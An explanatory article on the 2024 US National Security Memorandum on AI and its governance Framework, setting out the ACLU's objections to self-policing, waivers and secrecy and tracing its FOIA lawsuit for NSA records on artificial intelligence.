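# The ACLU's criticism of the 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI and its lawsuit for NSA records

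## What rules did the 2024 memorandum set for national security AI?

On 24 October 2024 President Joe Biden signed the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), or NSM-25, the first national security memorandum on AI. A companion document released the same day, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (the Framework), set out the detailed rules. It banned military and intelligence agencies from using AI for some purposes and required checks before they could use it for certain other risky purposes. President Donald Trump rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

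The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a nonprofit that litigates and lobbies for civil liberties in the United States, objected on the day of the signing that the rules mostly let agencies decide how to limit the risks. The ACLU's National Security Project began as an informal working group after the attacks of September 2001, according to the ACLU (2025), and now brings cases over surveillance, detention, discrimination and the use of force. Six months before the memorandum, the ACLU had sued for records on AI at the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence agency, under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The suit does not challenge the memorandum.

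### Why national security had separate rules

Executive Order 14110, Biden's broad order on AI of 30 October 2023, led to the memorandum. Section 4.8 gave two senior White House aides 270 days to submit a proposed national security memorandum to the president (Federal Register, 2023). The deadline was in late July 2024, about three months before Biden signed the memorandum. The order called for specific risk-management practices wherever national security AI might affect the rights or safety of "United States persons", a legal term that includes citizens and permanent residents, but for foreigners only "in appropriate contexts".

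The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had already written rules for most other federal uses of AI. *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually cited as M-24-10, was OMB's March 2024 policy. It required agencies to adopt minimum practices for AI that affected people's rights or safety by 1 December 2024, or stop using that AI. M-24-10 did not apply to AI inside a "national security system". In a footnote, OMB explained that other policy governed those systems, and cited the forthcoming national security memorandum and existing guidelines from the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies. M-24-10 also exempted the intelligence agencies from the minimum practices for all their AI, though it encouraged them to follow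 the practices anyway.

So a good deal depended on what counted as a national security system. The U.S. Code defines it, at 44 U.S.C. § 3552(b)(6), as an information system that an agency or its contractor runs and that meets at least one of these tests:

- it involves intelligence activities;
- it involves codemaking or codebreaking related to national security;
- it involves command and control of military forces;
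- it involves equipment that forms an integral part of a weapon;
- it is critical to carrying out a military or intelligence mission directly;
- it operates at all times under the procedures for classified information.

Routine business software, such as payroll or logistics, does not count as "critical" to a mission. But this exception applies only to the mission test, so a payroll system that runs entirely under classification procedures is still a national security system.

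The definition depends on the system, not on the agency that owns it. According to OMB (2024), some commenters on the draft of M-24-10 worried that an agency could cite a trivial national security purpose to keep law enforcement or immigration AI out of the rules. The Framework partly addressed this concern by placing all federal AI use under either M-24-10 or the Framework, so a system excluded from one would be covered by the other. The two texts still seem to have left a small gap. If an intelligence agency used AI in an ordinary unclassified office system, M-24-10 exempted the agency from the minimum practices, and the Framework did not cover the system.

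The memorandum covered the 18 elements of the intelligence community, plus any other federal agency when it used AI as part of a national security system. The law firm Covington's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) listed three exceptions: the Executive Office of the President, the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Election Commission. The departments the memorandum named included Defense, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce. They also included Justice and Homeland Security, so the rules extended to some domestic policing and border work.

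### The memorandum's objectives

The memorandum's three objectives were to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use powerful AI for national security "with appropriate safeguards", and to build international rules for the technology. Much of the text deals with chips, visas for skilled workers, tests of commercial models and faster procurement. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), described the memorandum as a way to "galvanize" the government's adoption of AI.

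Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, argued in a speech that officials will adopt AI faster if they know what they are allowed to do, because "uncertainty breeds caution" (Liang, 2024, *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, Arms Control Association). On this view, the Framework was partly a way to speed up adoption.

Section 4.2 of the memorandum listed what the Framework had to contain and called for it to match M-24-10 as closely as feasible. It also required the Framework to be public, although the memorandum itself had a classified annex. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of senior officials just below cabinet rank, approved the Framework and could update it.

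### Prohibited uses

The Framework regulated three categories of AI use: prohibited uses, high-impact uses and uses that affected federal personnel. For other uses, it encouraged agencies to follow its risk practices but did not require them to.

All nine prohibitions on the list barred agencies from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do certain things, so they covered what an agency was trying to do and not every effect a system might have. Most of the prohibitions had further limits.

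| Agencies could not use AI to | Limits in the wording |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising legal rights such as free speech and assembly | Only if "based solely on" that exercise |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Only if done "unlawfully" |
| Disadvantage people on grounds such as race, sex, religion or disability | Only if done "unlawfully" |
| Detect or infer someone's emotional state from data about them | Exception for "a lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting government staff |
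| Infer traits such as religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data | Only if "relying solely" on that data |
| Estimate civilian casualties and collateral damage before a strike | Permitted with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff |
| Decide a person's immigration classification or entry to the country | Only the "final determination" |
| Produce and circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Permitted with sufficient warning to the reader |
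| Remove the human "in the loop" from decisions on nuclear weapons | Only for actions "critical to" the president's decision to start or stop their use |

Where a ban used the word "unlawfully", the Framework prohibited only what some other law already prohibited. The word "solely" gave agencies more latitude. An agency broke the rule if it picked out people only because they had attended a protest, but it could argue that it had complied if it also considered their travel records. The rules on nuclear weapons and casualty estimates were more substantial, since they required human involvement and applied whether or not another law had been broken.

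The Framework was stricter than the civilian rules on emotion detection. M-24-10 required safeguards for it, while the Framework banned it, subject to the exception in the table.

### High-impact uses

AI was "high impact" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, human or civil rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to review every existing and planned use against this definition. AI that made only a minor contribution to a decision would not meet the definition, but the Framework gave no test for when a contribution became a principal basis.

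To make the job easier, the Framework also listed activities that it presumed to be high impact whenever AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" their outcome:

- tracking or identifying people in real time, from biometrics alone, for military or police action;
- classifying someone as a known or suspected terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where the label could affect their liberty, safety, job, immigration status or rights;
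- determining a person's immigration classification or admission to the country;
- the activities in an appendix to M-24-10, where they took place in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration;
- work on sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that someone might unintentionally turn into a weapon;
- deploying malicious software that lets AI rewrite code without human oversight, in ways that risk uncontrolled spread or damage to critical infrastructure;
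- using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence analysis.

Two of these high-impact uses correspond to prohibited ones. AI could not make the final decision on an asylum claim, but it could heavily influence the official who did, which counted as a high-impact use. An intelligence report written wholly by AI was allowed only if it carried a warning, and the minimum practices then applied to it.

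The appendix to M-24-10 added a long list of domestic uses, including facial recognition, the prediction of crimes and offenders, licence plate readers, social media monitoring in law enforcement, and risk scores for travellers and immigrants. It also covered using AI to apply physical force. But the Framework applied these entries only to uses with one of the three links to the United States. If an intelligence agency used AI to monitor the social media of foreigners abroad, the appendix created no automatic presumption, and the agency had to check whether the use met the general definition.

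The word "presumed" is a little odd in the Framework, which contained no procedure for rebutting the presumption. Under M-24-10, an agency's Chief AI Officer, the official in charge of compliance, could rebut the presumption with a documented risk assessment and had to report the decision to OMB. Perhaps the Framework's drafters meant the list to be firm, or perhaps they left the matter to each agency.

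For AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, the Framework deferred to Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and any later policy. It therefore did not set its own rules for the best-known worry about military AI, a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human operator. It did regulate some decisions close to the use of force, such as the casualty estimates above.

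### The minimum practices

Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following minimum practices before using high-impact AI. The deadline applied to both new and existing systems.

The agency first had to write a risk and impact assessment. The assessment had to identify the AI's purpose, expected benefits and potential risks, show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, and cover the ways the system might fail. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency "should not" use the system. The agency also had to assess the quality of the data behind the AI, as far as practicable. If the developer of a commercial model kept its training data private, the agency had to get a sufficient description from the supplier.

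The agency next had to test the system in a realistic context to confirm that it performed as intended and that the agency had reduced the risks enough. If the system failed this test, the agency should not use it. The Framework encouraged trial runs and limited releases as a last stage.

The next step was an independent evaluation, "to the extent practicable". The reviewers could not have been directly involved in developing the system, but they could work for the same agency, and the Framework suggested the Chief AI Officer as one possibility. M-24-10 also allowed reviewers from inside the agency, but it required the evaluation without the "practicable" qualifier.

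Agencies then had to look for anything that might contribute to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. Where applicable, they had to check whether a model was markedly less accurate for some demographic groups than for others. One example would be a face recognition system that misidentifies one group more often than another.

The system's users needed training in its limits and likely failures, and agencies had to guard against "automation bias", the tendency to trust a machine's answers too readily. Agencies also had to ensure "appropriate" human consideration or oversight of decisions based on AI, make specific people accountable for those decisions, and give staff a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses. The Framework did not require a human to approve each decision.

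Once a system was running, the Framework required the agency to monitor and test it regularly, hold human reviews "at appropriate intervals" and deal with new risks "as appropriate". Its monitoring provisions contained no instruction to shut a system down. The Framework differed most clearly from M-24-10 on these points. M-24-10 required a human review at least once a year and after any significant change, and it told agencies to stop using an AI system, as soon as practicable, if its risks stayed above an acceptable level.

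Service members, federal civilian employees and people with a federal job offer got additional protection when AI significantly influenced decisions about their careers or health. Agencies had to tell them when AI had informed an adverse decision, as far as other law and policy allowed, and offer a route to human review where practicable. The practices for high-impact AI did not require comparable notice or appeal for members of the public whom AI had helped label as security threats.

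Chief AI Officers could waive individual practices for a particular system, and the Framework relied on annual inventories, internal oversight officials and some public reporting to track what agencies did. A footnote stated that the Framework created no right enforceable against the government, and the memorandum ended with the same disclaimer. A person harmed by an agency's breach of the Framework therefore could not sue over the breach itself and would have needed a claim under the Constitution or a statute. Presidential directives routinely include this disclaimer, and NSPM-11 has it too.

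## What did the ACLU object to, and does the text bear it out?

In December 2023, well before the memorandum came out, the ACLU argued to a Senate forum that national security agencies should not get weaker rules than other agencies. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey* (2023), Toomey, deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, criticised a "two-tiered approach" that gave most agencies firm safeguards and left intelligence and defense agencies to a policy that did not yet exist. He wanted equivalent protections "wherever possible", with exceptions only for specific uses where security needs strictly justified them. He asked senators to urge the president to extend OMB's draft rules to these agencies, and to legislate if necessary.

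### The ACLU's earlier requests

A day before the forum, the ACLU (2023) had sent OMB its comments on the draft of M-24-10. Executive Order 14110 excluded national security systems from OMB's rules but did not exclude the intelligence agencies as such, so the ACLU argued that OMB could at least apply the minimum practices to those agencies' other AI. OMB's final text still exempted the agencies. The ACLU also wanted every agency to identify the AI it regarded as part of a national security system and explain why, to guard against misuse of the label.

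When OMB issued M-24-10 in March 2024, the ACLU called it "an important step, but only a step". It welcomed the new openness about waivers, but said that intelligence agencies still lacked specific rules for AI and clear ways to enforce them.

The longest list of requests came in a mid-2024 letter to the White House about the coming memorandum, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, posted. The ACLU signed it, along with the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) and nine other groups. They asked the administration to:

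- use M-24-10 as the baseline;
- disclose which systems the memorandum covered, if necessary through unclassified summaries;
- report regularly to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs;
- strengthen agencies' internal privacy and civil rights offices;
- allow waivers only where strictly necessary and for a limited time;
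- ban or heavily restrict uses such as target selection, emotion recognition, predictive policing and social media monitoring.

The groups did not want agencies to be the only ones checking their own compliance, which they compared to grading one's own homework. In August the ACLU (2024) also made strong AI safeguards one of its priorities for a possible Kamala Harris presidency.

The administration granted a fair number of these requests. The Framework set minimum practices resembling OMB's, banned most emotion detection, and put a time limit on waivers. It still permitted predictive policing and social media monitoring as high-impact uses. The administration granted much less of what was requested on outside oversight and public disclosure.

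### The October objections and the officials' case

The ACLU issued a release on the day of the signing, saying in the headline that the rules "Lack Key Protections". It said the government was giving national security agencies too much discretion and would let them "police themselves", according to the Associated Press story by Klepper (2024), *New rules for US national security agencies balance AI's promise with need*. Liang quoted another passage of the release, in which the ACLU said the policy imposed "few substantive safeguards on a wide range of AI-driven activities".

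Toomey gave a more detailed critique in Just Security's *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, a collection of expert reactions. He credited the administration with some "commonsense measures", such as requiring agencies to track their AI systems and assess them for risk and bias. But he thought the bans were too narrow and the rules provided too little independent oversight and transparency. He also objected that people harmed by AI would get neither notice nor redress.

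Officials defended the rules largely by arguing that clear limits would speed up adoption. One official made this argument in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach to Harnessing the Power of AI* (2024). Sullivan (2024) also made it in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, where he compared the rules to early railroad safety standards, which he said had let trains run faster.

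The railroad comparison arguably helps the ACLU more than it helps Sullivan. Congress set the best-known American railroad standards in the Safety Appliance Act of 1893, and an outside regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, enforced them. An agency may well move faster with clear rules, but we can infer little from that about who should check that it follows them.

Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, supported the approach. *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States* called government-wide rules "a reasonable and responsible step" that should streamline adoption. Castro was more worried that American regulators would hold back the country's AI companies.

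### Self-policing

The Framework gave each agency 60 days to appoint a Chief AI Officer and set up an AI Governance Board, if it did not already have them. The board consisted of the agency's own senior officials, including those responsible for cybersecurity, budget, law, and privacy and civil liberties. The Chief AI Officer, or someone the officer picked, chaired it. Under M-24-10, the deputy secretary chaired the board at large civilian agencies.

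This made one person, the Chief AI Officer, responsible for advocating for AI within the agency, removing barriers to its use, enforcing the Framework and deciding on waivers. The officer could also carry out the "independent" evaluation of a high-impact system, and that evaluation then went to the board the officer chaired.

Each agency also needed officials to oversee privacy, civil liberties, transparency and safety. They reported directly to the agency head or the principal deputy, and department heads had to make sure these officials had enough information, training and money. The Framework listed tasks for them, such as reviewing misuse, reporting it to agency leaders and ensuring that the agency had a way to handle complaints, but only as tasks that "should be considered".

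Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center doubted that such officials could do the job. She wrote in Just Security that the Department of Homeland Security's privacy and civil rights offices had "consistently failed to check abuses" such as religious profiling and intelligence reports on journalists. She blamed the offices' weak legal powers and a lack of support from the department's leaders.

So the ACLU was right that the Framework gave nobody outside the executive branch a role in approving or inspecting these systems. "Police themselves" is a slight exaggeration, though, because agencies had to report their high-impact uses and their waivers to the president's national security adviser, who did not work for them.

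Toomey also noted, correctly, that neither document mentioned the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. But under the Framework, privacy and civil liberties officers were to include waivers in the reports they already made under a 2007 statute, Public Law 110-53, which go to congressional committees and the board. The committees and the board would therefore have learned something about waivers, but only after they were granted and only what the officers chose to report.

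Other advocacy groups shared the ACLU's view. EPIC's *White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI* (2024) found that oversight seemed to be mostly internal. Miller's *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups* (2024) reported that CDT joined the ACLU in saying the memorandum relied too much on agencies to police themselves.

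Some former White House officials had similar concerns. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who had been a legal adviser to the National Security Council, gave the administration "significant credit" in Just Security but thought agencies should have to justify their AI to people further from the operations. She suggested that the council lead a review of high-impact uses across agencies, which the Framework did not provide for. Brianna Rosen, a former council official, objected to the lack of a mandatory external oversight board but saw common rules as a real improvement on the previous patchwork.

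Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, was more positive. He thought the protections went well beyond what the law required, and he liked that officials could update the Framework more easily than the memorandum. That would also make the Framework easier to weaken.

The rules also depended on who was president. Castro predicted in Roll Call's *Biden’s AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) that a Trump administration would probably "just pull the plug". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, called the memorandum progress in its *FLI Statement on White House National Security Memorandum* (2024) but urged the government to move from voluntary commitments to mandatory requirements.

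### Waivers and other ways out

In 2023 the ACLU asked OMB to limit waivers, and the 2024 letter repeated the request for national security AI. Toomey's October critique did not discuss waivers.

Under the Framework, a Chief AI Officer could waive one or more minimum practices for a specific AI application or component. The officer had to assess the risks of that system in its context and find in writing that following the practice would do one of three things:

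- increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety;
- create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations";
- create "exceptionally grave damage to national security".

The last of these is a high bar, and the government uses the same phrase to define top secret information. The second is much lower, since the officer judged which impediments were unacceptable. An officer needed only one of the three grounds, so meeting the lower bar was enough. That bar was also weaker than the "strictly necessary" test the ACLU and its allies had requested.

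The officer had to consult the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers "or other relevant agency officials". The "or" apparently allowed an officer to grant a waiver without consulting anyone whose job was to protect civil liberties. A waiver lasted up to a year, but the Framework did not limit how often the officer could renew it.

Waivers were subject to some real controls. Chief AI Officers could not delegate the power to grant them. They had to report each waiver to agency leaders immediately and to the department head and the national security adviser within three days, whereas M-24-10 gave civilian agencies 30 days to tell OMB. They also had to review every waiver each year and reassess it if the system's circumstances changed significantly. As Liang pointed out, no waiver could permit a prohibited use.

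Rosen took the waivers to mean that "the executive branch is not tying its hands". Brandon Pugh of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, by contrast, argued in the same Just Security collection that China would not respect American guardrails, and that officials should keep reviewing the restricted categories to avoid unduly limiting national security uses. The waivers partly addressed his concern, because an agency could set aside a practice that hindered its work without outside approval.

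Toomey and Patel both pointed out that the word "solely" in the bans gave agencies room to avoid them. Toomey said that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long got around similar limits by naming some further reason, however vague. But an agency that avoided a ban could still have to follow the minimum practices. For example, if it had a second reason to track a protester and used AI to monitor the person's social media for a police investigation in the United States, the Framework presumed that use to be high impact.

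### Secrecy

Of the ACLU's objections, the text most fully supports the one about secrecy. The Framework produced a lot of documentation, but the government did not make most of the useful detail public.

| Information | Who had to receive it | What the public had to get |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly inventory of high-impact uses, with their purposes, benefits and risks | National security adviser | Nothing |
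| Scope, justification and evidence for each waiver | Agency leaders, department head and national security adviser | Total number of waivers and how many were active |
| Independent evaluation of a system | The agency's AI Governance Board | Nothing |
| Results of regular monitoring | The system's operators | Nothing |
| Prohibited and high-impact categories added by a department | National security adviser | The list, minus any classified annex |
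| Yearly report by oversight officials | At least the head of the agency | As much as secrecy rules and other law allowed |

The public lists named categories of AI, so a reader might have learned that a department had added a new type of surveillance to its high-impact list, but not whether the department had any such system. The waiver totals were not much more informative, because a waiver for a translation tool with ten users would have counted the same as one for software that screened every arriving passenger. M-24-10, by contrast, required civilian agencies to publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allowed.

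The yearly oversight reports could have filled in some of the detail. Patel planned to "wait and see", but noted in Just Security that such reports had often been sanitized. She also raised the more basic problem that outsiders did not know which programs came under the Framework and which under M-24-10. The ACLU had asked OMB to fix this in 2023. EPIC also found that the rules gave little detail about what public reports would contain.

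The ACLU had not asked for full disclosure, which weakens the objection that a public inventory of intelligence AI would also inform the people under surveillance. Its 2023 comments accepted "a strict declassification review process" for inventories, and the 2024 letter proposed unclassified summaries. The Framework could have required a redacted inventory while still allowing some systems to stay secret.

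The objection lasted as long as the memorandum did. In June 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was still complaining that secrecy kept training data and surveillance uses out of plaintiffs' reach (Guariglia 2026, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia*). Anyone who wanted more information than the Framework offered could file a FOIA request, as the ACLU had already done with the NSA.

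### A traveller and a threat score

To see how these provisions would have worked together, suppose an AI tool in a national security system scores people flying to the United States. It labels one woman a possible security threat, and border officers detain her for hours and search her phone.

A real system, the Department of Homeland Security's Automated Targeting System, does something similar. According to Toomey, it applies secret rules to biographical and other data to assess whether people pose a threat, and its results can lead to long detentions, intrusive searches and unexplained visa refusals. He told the Senate forum that the public had no data on the system's reliability and that people received no notice when its results counted against them.

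The Framework would have allowed the hypothetical tool but presumed it to be high impact, because it helped classify people as security threats. The department would therefore have had to assess the tool's risks, test it in realistic conditions and check whether it was less accurate for some groups of travellers. It would also have had to train the officers who used it and make someone accountable for their decisions. These checks might have prevented the mistake, a benefit even if the traveller never hears of them.

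Suppose the department has no data on travellers' ethnicity or religion, so it cannot compare error rates across those groups. The Chief AI Officer could decide that collecting the data would endanger privacy, and waive that part of the bias check. The officer would have some grounds for this. The officer could also grant a waiver on the ground that keeping the tool off until testing was complete would impede critical border operations. Either waiver could last a year and be renewed.

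The department head and the national security adviser would know about the waiver within three days. The department's privacy officers would have to describe it in their annual reporting, so Congress might find out later. The public would see the department's total number of waivers rise by one.

The Framework gave the woman no right to know that AI had contributed to her detention or to have a person reconsider the score. She could complain through the department's existing redress program for travellers, but the Framework did not require the department to tell her about the AI in its reply.

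The Framework's notice and appeal provisions covered only federal personnel and people with federal job offers. Toomey overlooked these provisions when he wrote in Just Security that the memorandum was "silent" on notice and redress for individuals, but his criticism holds for everyone else.

An agency may have good reason not to warn a genuine suspect, and Toomey accepted that the form and timing of notice could depend on context. Such reasons might justify delaying notice or leaving out details, but it is harder to see why they would justify giving no notice to someone whom officers have already questioned, cleared and released. The civilian rules in M-24-10 were more generous even about routine checks, letting air travellers opt out of the Transportation Security Administration's facial recognition without losing their place in line, The Washington Times (2024) reported.

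## What records did the ACLU sue for, and what has come out?

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a federal agency must release any requested record unless one of nine exemptions applies, so a request can bring out details that the Framework did not make public. The ACLU made a broad request to intelligence and security agencies in 2021. In March 2024 it made a narrower one about the National Security Agency (NSA), and it sued seven weeks later. At least one of the documents it requested, a 2022 report on the NSA's AI, has since become available in some form, because the Defense Department's inspector general posted a copy. The office gives no reason for posting it, so it is unclear whether the lawsuit led to its release.

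### How a FOIA case works

An agency ordinarily has 20 working days to answer a request. It can take another 10 in "unusual circumstances", for example if it has to collect records from other offices or consult another agency. By the deadline, the agency must tell the requester what it will release and withhold, but it can send the records later. Agencies often miss the deadline. The main consequence is that the requester can go to court without first finishing an appeal inside the agency.

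A requester can also ask for expedited processing, which moves the request up the queue. An organization that mainly spreads information to the public qualifies if it urgently needs the records to inform people about government activity. The agency has 10 calendar days to decide whether to expedite. If it agrees, it has to process the request "as soon as practicable", with no fixed deadline.

Three exemptions matter most for intelligence records:

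- **Exemption 1** covers information that the government has properly classified under an executive order.
- **Exemption 3** covers information that another statute protects from disclosure.
- **Exemption 5** covers, among other things, drafts and advice that officials exchange before making a decision. It generally does not cover the final decision, and this protection for internal deliberation ends after 25 years.

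Exemption 3 is especially useful to the NSA because a 1959 statute, now 50 U.S.C. § 3605, protects information about the agency's functions and activities. The NSA can rely on that statute without showing any harm, whereas Exemption 1 requires the government to explain how disclosure could damage national security. Read literally, the statute covers almost anything a record could reveal about how the NSA uses AI, classified or not.

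The NSA does release some material. The Black Vault, a website that publishes government records, obtained 60 pages of the agency's data mining reports for 2017 and 2018. The NSA withheld parts of them under the executive order on classification and two secrecy statutes. According to the released text, the agency looks for predictive patterns in data to find previously unknown people who may pose a threat. The NSA might release an AI roadmap in a similar form, leaving in the general purpose and removing the details of particular systems.

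If a requester sues, the judge decides independently whether the exemptions apply, and the agency has the burden of proof. The agency usually submits sworn declarations describing what it withheld and why. The judge can also inspect the records in private. If only part of a record is exempt, the agency must release whatever it can reasonably separate from that part.

Judges tend to defer to these declarations when national security is at stake. In *Turse v. DOD*, a case about a US drone strike in Somalia, the court let the Defense Department withhold an investigation report and a slide because its declaration adequately explained the harm from disclosure (Mulvey, 2025, *Court opinions issued Feb. 24, 2024*). The requester argued that officials had classified the records for an improper purpose, but the court found no evidence of this.

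Courts can still reject a weak explanation for withholding records. A journalist sued the Defense Department for records on its use of AI, and the department withheld 5,000 pages under an exemption for critical infrastructure. Law360's *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (2024) reported that in September 2024 a federal judge in Washington found the department had not adequately explained how the exemption applied. The judge did not order the records released, but denied both sides' requests for judgment and allowed them to try again.

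In a FOIA case, a court can order an agency to search for records, process them on a schedule, release any it improperly withheld and pay the requester's legal costs. The court cannot order the NSA to change how it uses AI or to write a report that does not exist.

### The 2021 request

The ACLU filed its request in March 2021, after the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise on the technology, released a report of about 750 pages. The commission wanted the United States to adopt AI throughout its national security agencies. According to Axios' *ACLU to FOIA information about national security uses of AI* (2021), Toomey was particularly concerned about vetting and screening at agencies like the Department of Homeland Security, and about tools that analyze voice, data and video. In the request, the ACLU (2021) wrote that the public knew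 "almost nothing" about what AI the intelligence agencies were building or using, or what policies limited it in practice.

The ACLU probably learned little about the NSA from this earlier request. In its 2024 request and complaint, the ACLU cited no records from the earlier request and relied on the commission's report, officials' speeches and press interviews. It was also still arguing in 2024 that the public knew little about the NSA's AI tools.

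### The 2024 request

By then the ACLU could ask for particular documents because NSA officials had mentioned them. In July 2023 the agency's deputy director, George Barnes, described an "AI roadmap". In September its director, General Paul Nakasone, said the NSA had completed a strategic study of AI for its missions, according to Defense One's *NSA ‘recently completed’ AI strategic study, director says* (2023).

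Such statements help a requester because intelligence agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that they have a record at all. The NSA won *Wilner v. NSA* (2009) this way, after lawyers for Guantánamo detainees asked whether it had intercepted their own communications. The NSA would find it much harder to give that response about a study its own director had announced at a conference.

The ACLU sent identical requests to the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department's inspector general on 7 March 2024. The ACLU's *Request Under Freedom of Information Act Concerning the National Security Agency’s Use* (2024) sought three categories of records:

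1. the 2022 report by the Defense Department and NSA inspectors general on the NSA's integration of AI, and any records of responses to it;
2. roadmaps, strategic plans, studies, inventories and reports on the NSA's use of AI or machine learning, created since the start of 2023;
3. assessments, audits, presentations and similar records on what the NSA's actual or proposed use of AI meant for privacy, civil liberties or civil rights, created since the start of 2022.

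The plans and studies the ACLU wanted included Barnes's "AI roadmap", Nakasone's "roadmap for AI/ML" and "strategic study", a "five-year plan", a "60-day study" of generative AI, and a roadmap for using AI in cyber operations that Congress required in the defense authorization act for 2023. The last could be the most informative, since Congress wanted it to identify the AI systems already in use.

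Some of these names may refer to the same document. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the 60-day study was meant to develop a roadmap for AI and machine learning. Nakasone also headed US Cyber Command, the military's cyber operations force, so the documents may not all belong to the NSA alone. The ACLU could not tell from outside, so it made sense to list every description officials had used.

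The privacy and civil liberties assessments bear most directly on the ACLU's concerns. A roadmap might show what the NSA planned to do with AI, but not whether anyone had considered how this would affect Americans whose calls the agency had collected. The assessments may be hard to get because officials often write them as advice before a decision, which Exemption 5 protects. It would also be informative if the agencies replied that they had no such records.

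The ACLU cited the coming memorandum as one reason to expedite processing. Toomey and Shaiba Rather, an ACLU fellow, wrote in the request that people needed basic facts about the NSA's AI to help develop safeguards for it.

### The agencies' responses and the lawsuit

None of the three agencies had released any records by 25 April 2024, according to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024). All three had acknowledged the request and put off deciding whether to waive fees, but they differed on whether to expedite it.

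| Agency | First reply | Expedited processing | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | 15 March | Denied | Filed 21 March, denied 12 April |
| ODNI | 15 March | Denied | Filed 21 March, still pending on 25 April |
| Defense Department inspector general | 8 March | Assigned to the expedited queue | None |

The inspector general's office warned that it might miss the 20-day deadline because of unusual circumstances. Even with the 10-day extension, the deadline would have passed on about 18 April.

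A week later, the ACLU sued the NSA, ODNI and the Defense Department in the federal court for the Southern District of New York (*ACLU v. NSA*, No. 24-cv-3147). It asked the court to order a thorough search, immediate processing and release of the records, a fee waiver, and payment of its legal costs.

The complaint was mostly about delay. The agencies had not yet claimed any exemption, so the court had no withheld passages to consider. A FOIA suit often begins this way and becomes a dispute about secrecy only after the agency has processed the records. The ACLU also argued that the agencies' silence conflicted with ODNI's promise of transparency in its 2020 AI ethics principles. But those principles do not override FOIA's exemptions, so they would not help the ACLU much if the agencies invoked one.

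Officials had confirmed some of the NSA's uses of AI, such as identifying speakers, processing human language and monitoring US networks for cyber threats. The ACLU said only that the NSA "may" be using AI to choose surveillance targets automatically or to search large datasets for sensitive information about people in the United States, so its complaint isn't evidence that the agency does either. After describing the known uses to FedScoop for *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*, Toomey said, "that's about all we know".

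### The 2022 inspectors general report

The Defense Department's inspector general announced an evaluation of the NSA's AI in August 2020. A year later, the office ended that evaluation and said it would start again jointly with the NSA's own inspector general. The two offices issued their report on 17 October 2022.

They classified the report, but the public did get a short summary. In the NSA Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2023), the office explained that the evaluators had looked at how the NSA was integrating AI into signals intelligence, the interception of communications and other electronic signals, and whether it was following government guidance and strategy. They found that the NSA had taken steps to integrate AI but needed to improve in two areas:

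- keeping an inventory of its AI capabilities across the agency;
- developing, applying and communicating its requirements for documenting AI tools.

The evaluators also found that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office, could improve a report Congress had requested on AI activities. They made two recommendations to the NSA and one to the Defense Department.

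The finding about inventories matters because an agency can't reliably apply the Framework's minimum practices if it doesn't know what AI it has. The finding dates from 2022, though, and the NSA had two years to improve before the Framework came out.

The summary did not mention privacy, civil liberties or errors that affected individuals. The evaluators' stated aim was to assess how well the NSA was integrating AI, so the omission doesn't show that they looked for such problems or that they found none. The full report may cover these topics.

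In April 2024 the ACLU said in its complaint that neither agency had released the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), even in declassified form. The office's web page for the report now links to a copy in its FOIA reading room, an online collection of released records. The page still labels the report as classified, so the copy is presumably redacted.

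The timing makes it plausible that the ACLU's request prompted the release, since the office had put that request in its expedited queue. But someone else could have requested the report. FOIA also requires agencies to post a released record if three people have requested it or if others are likely to request it. The office gives no date for the posting and does not mention the lawsuit.

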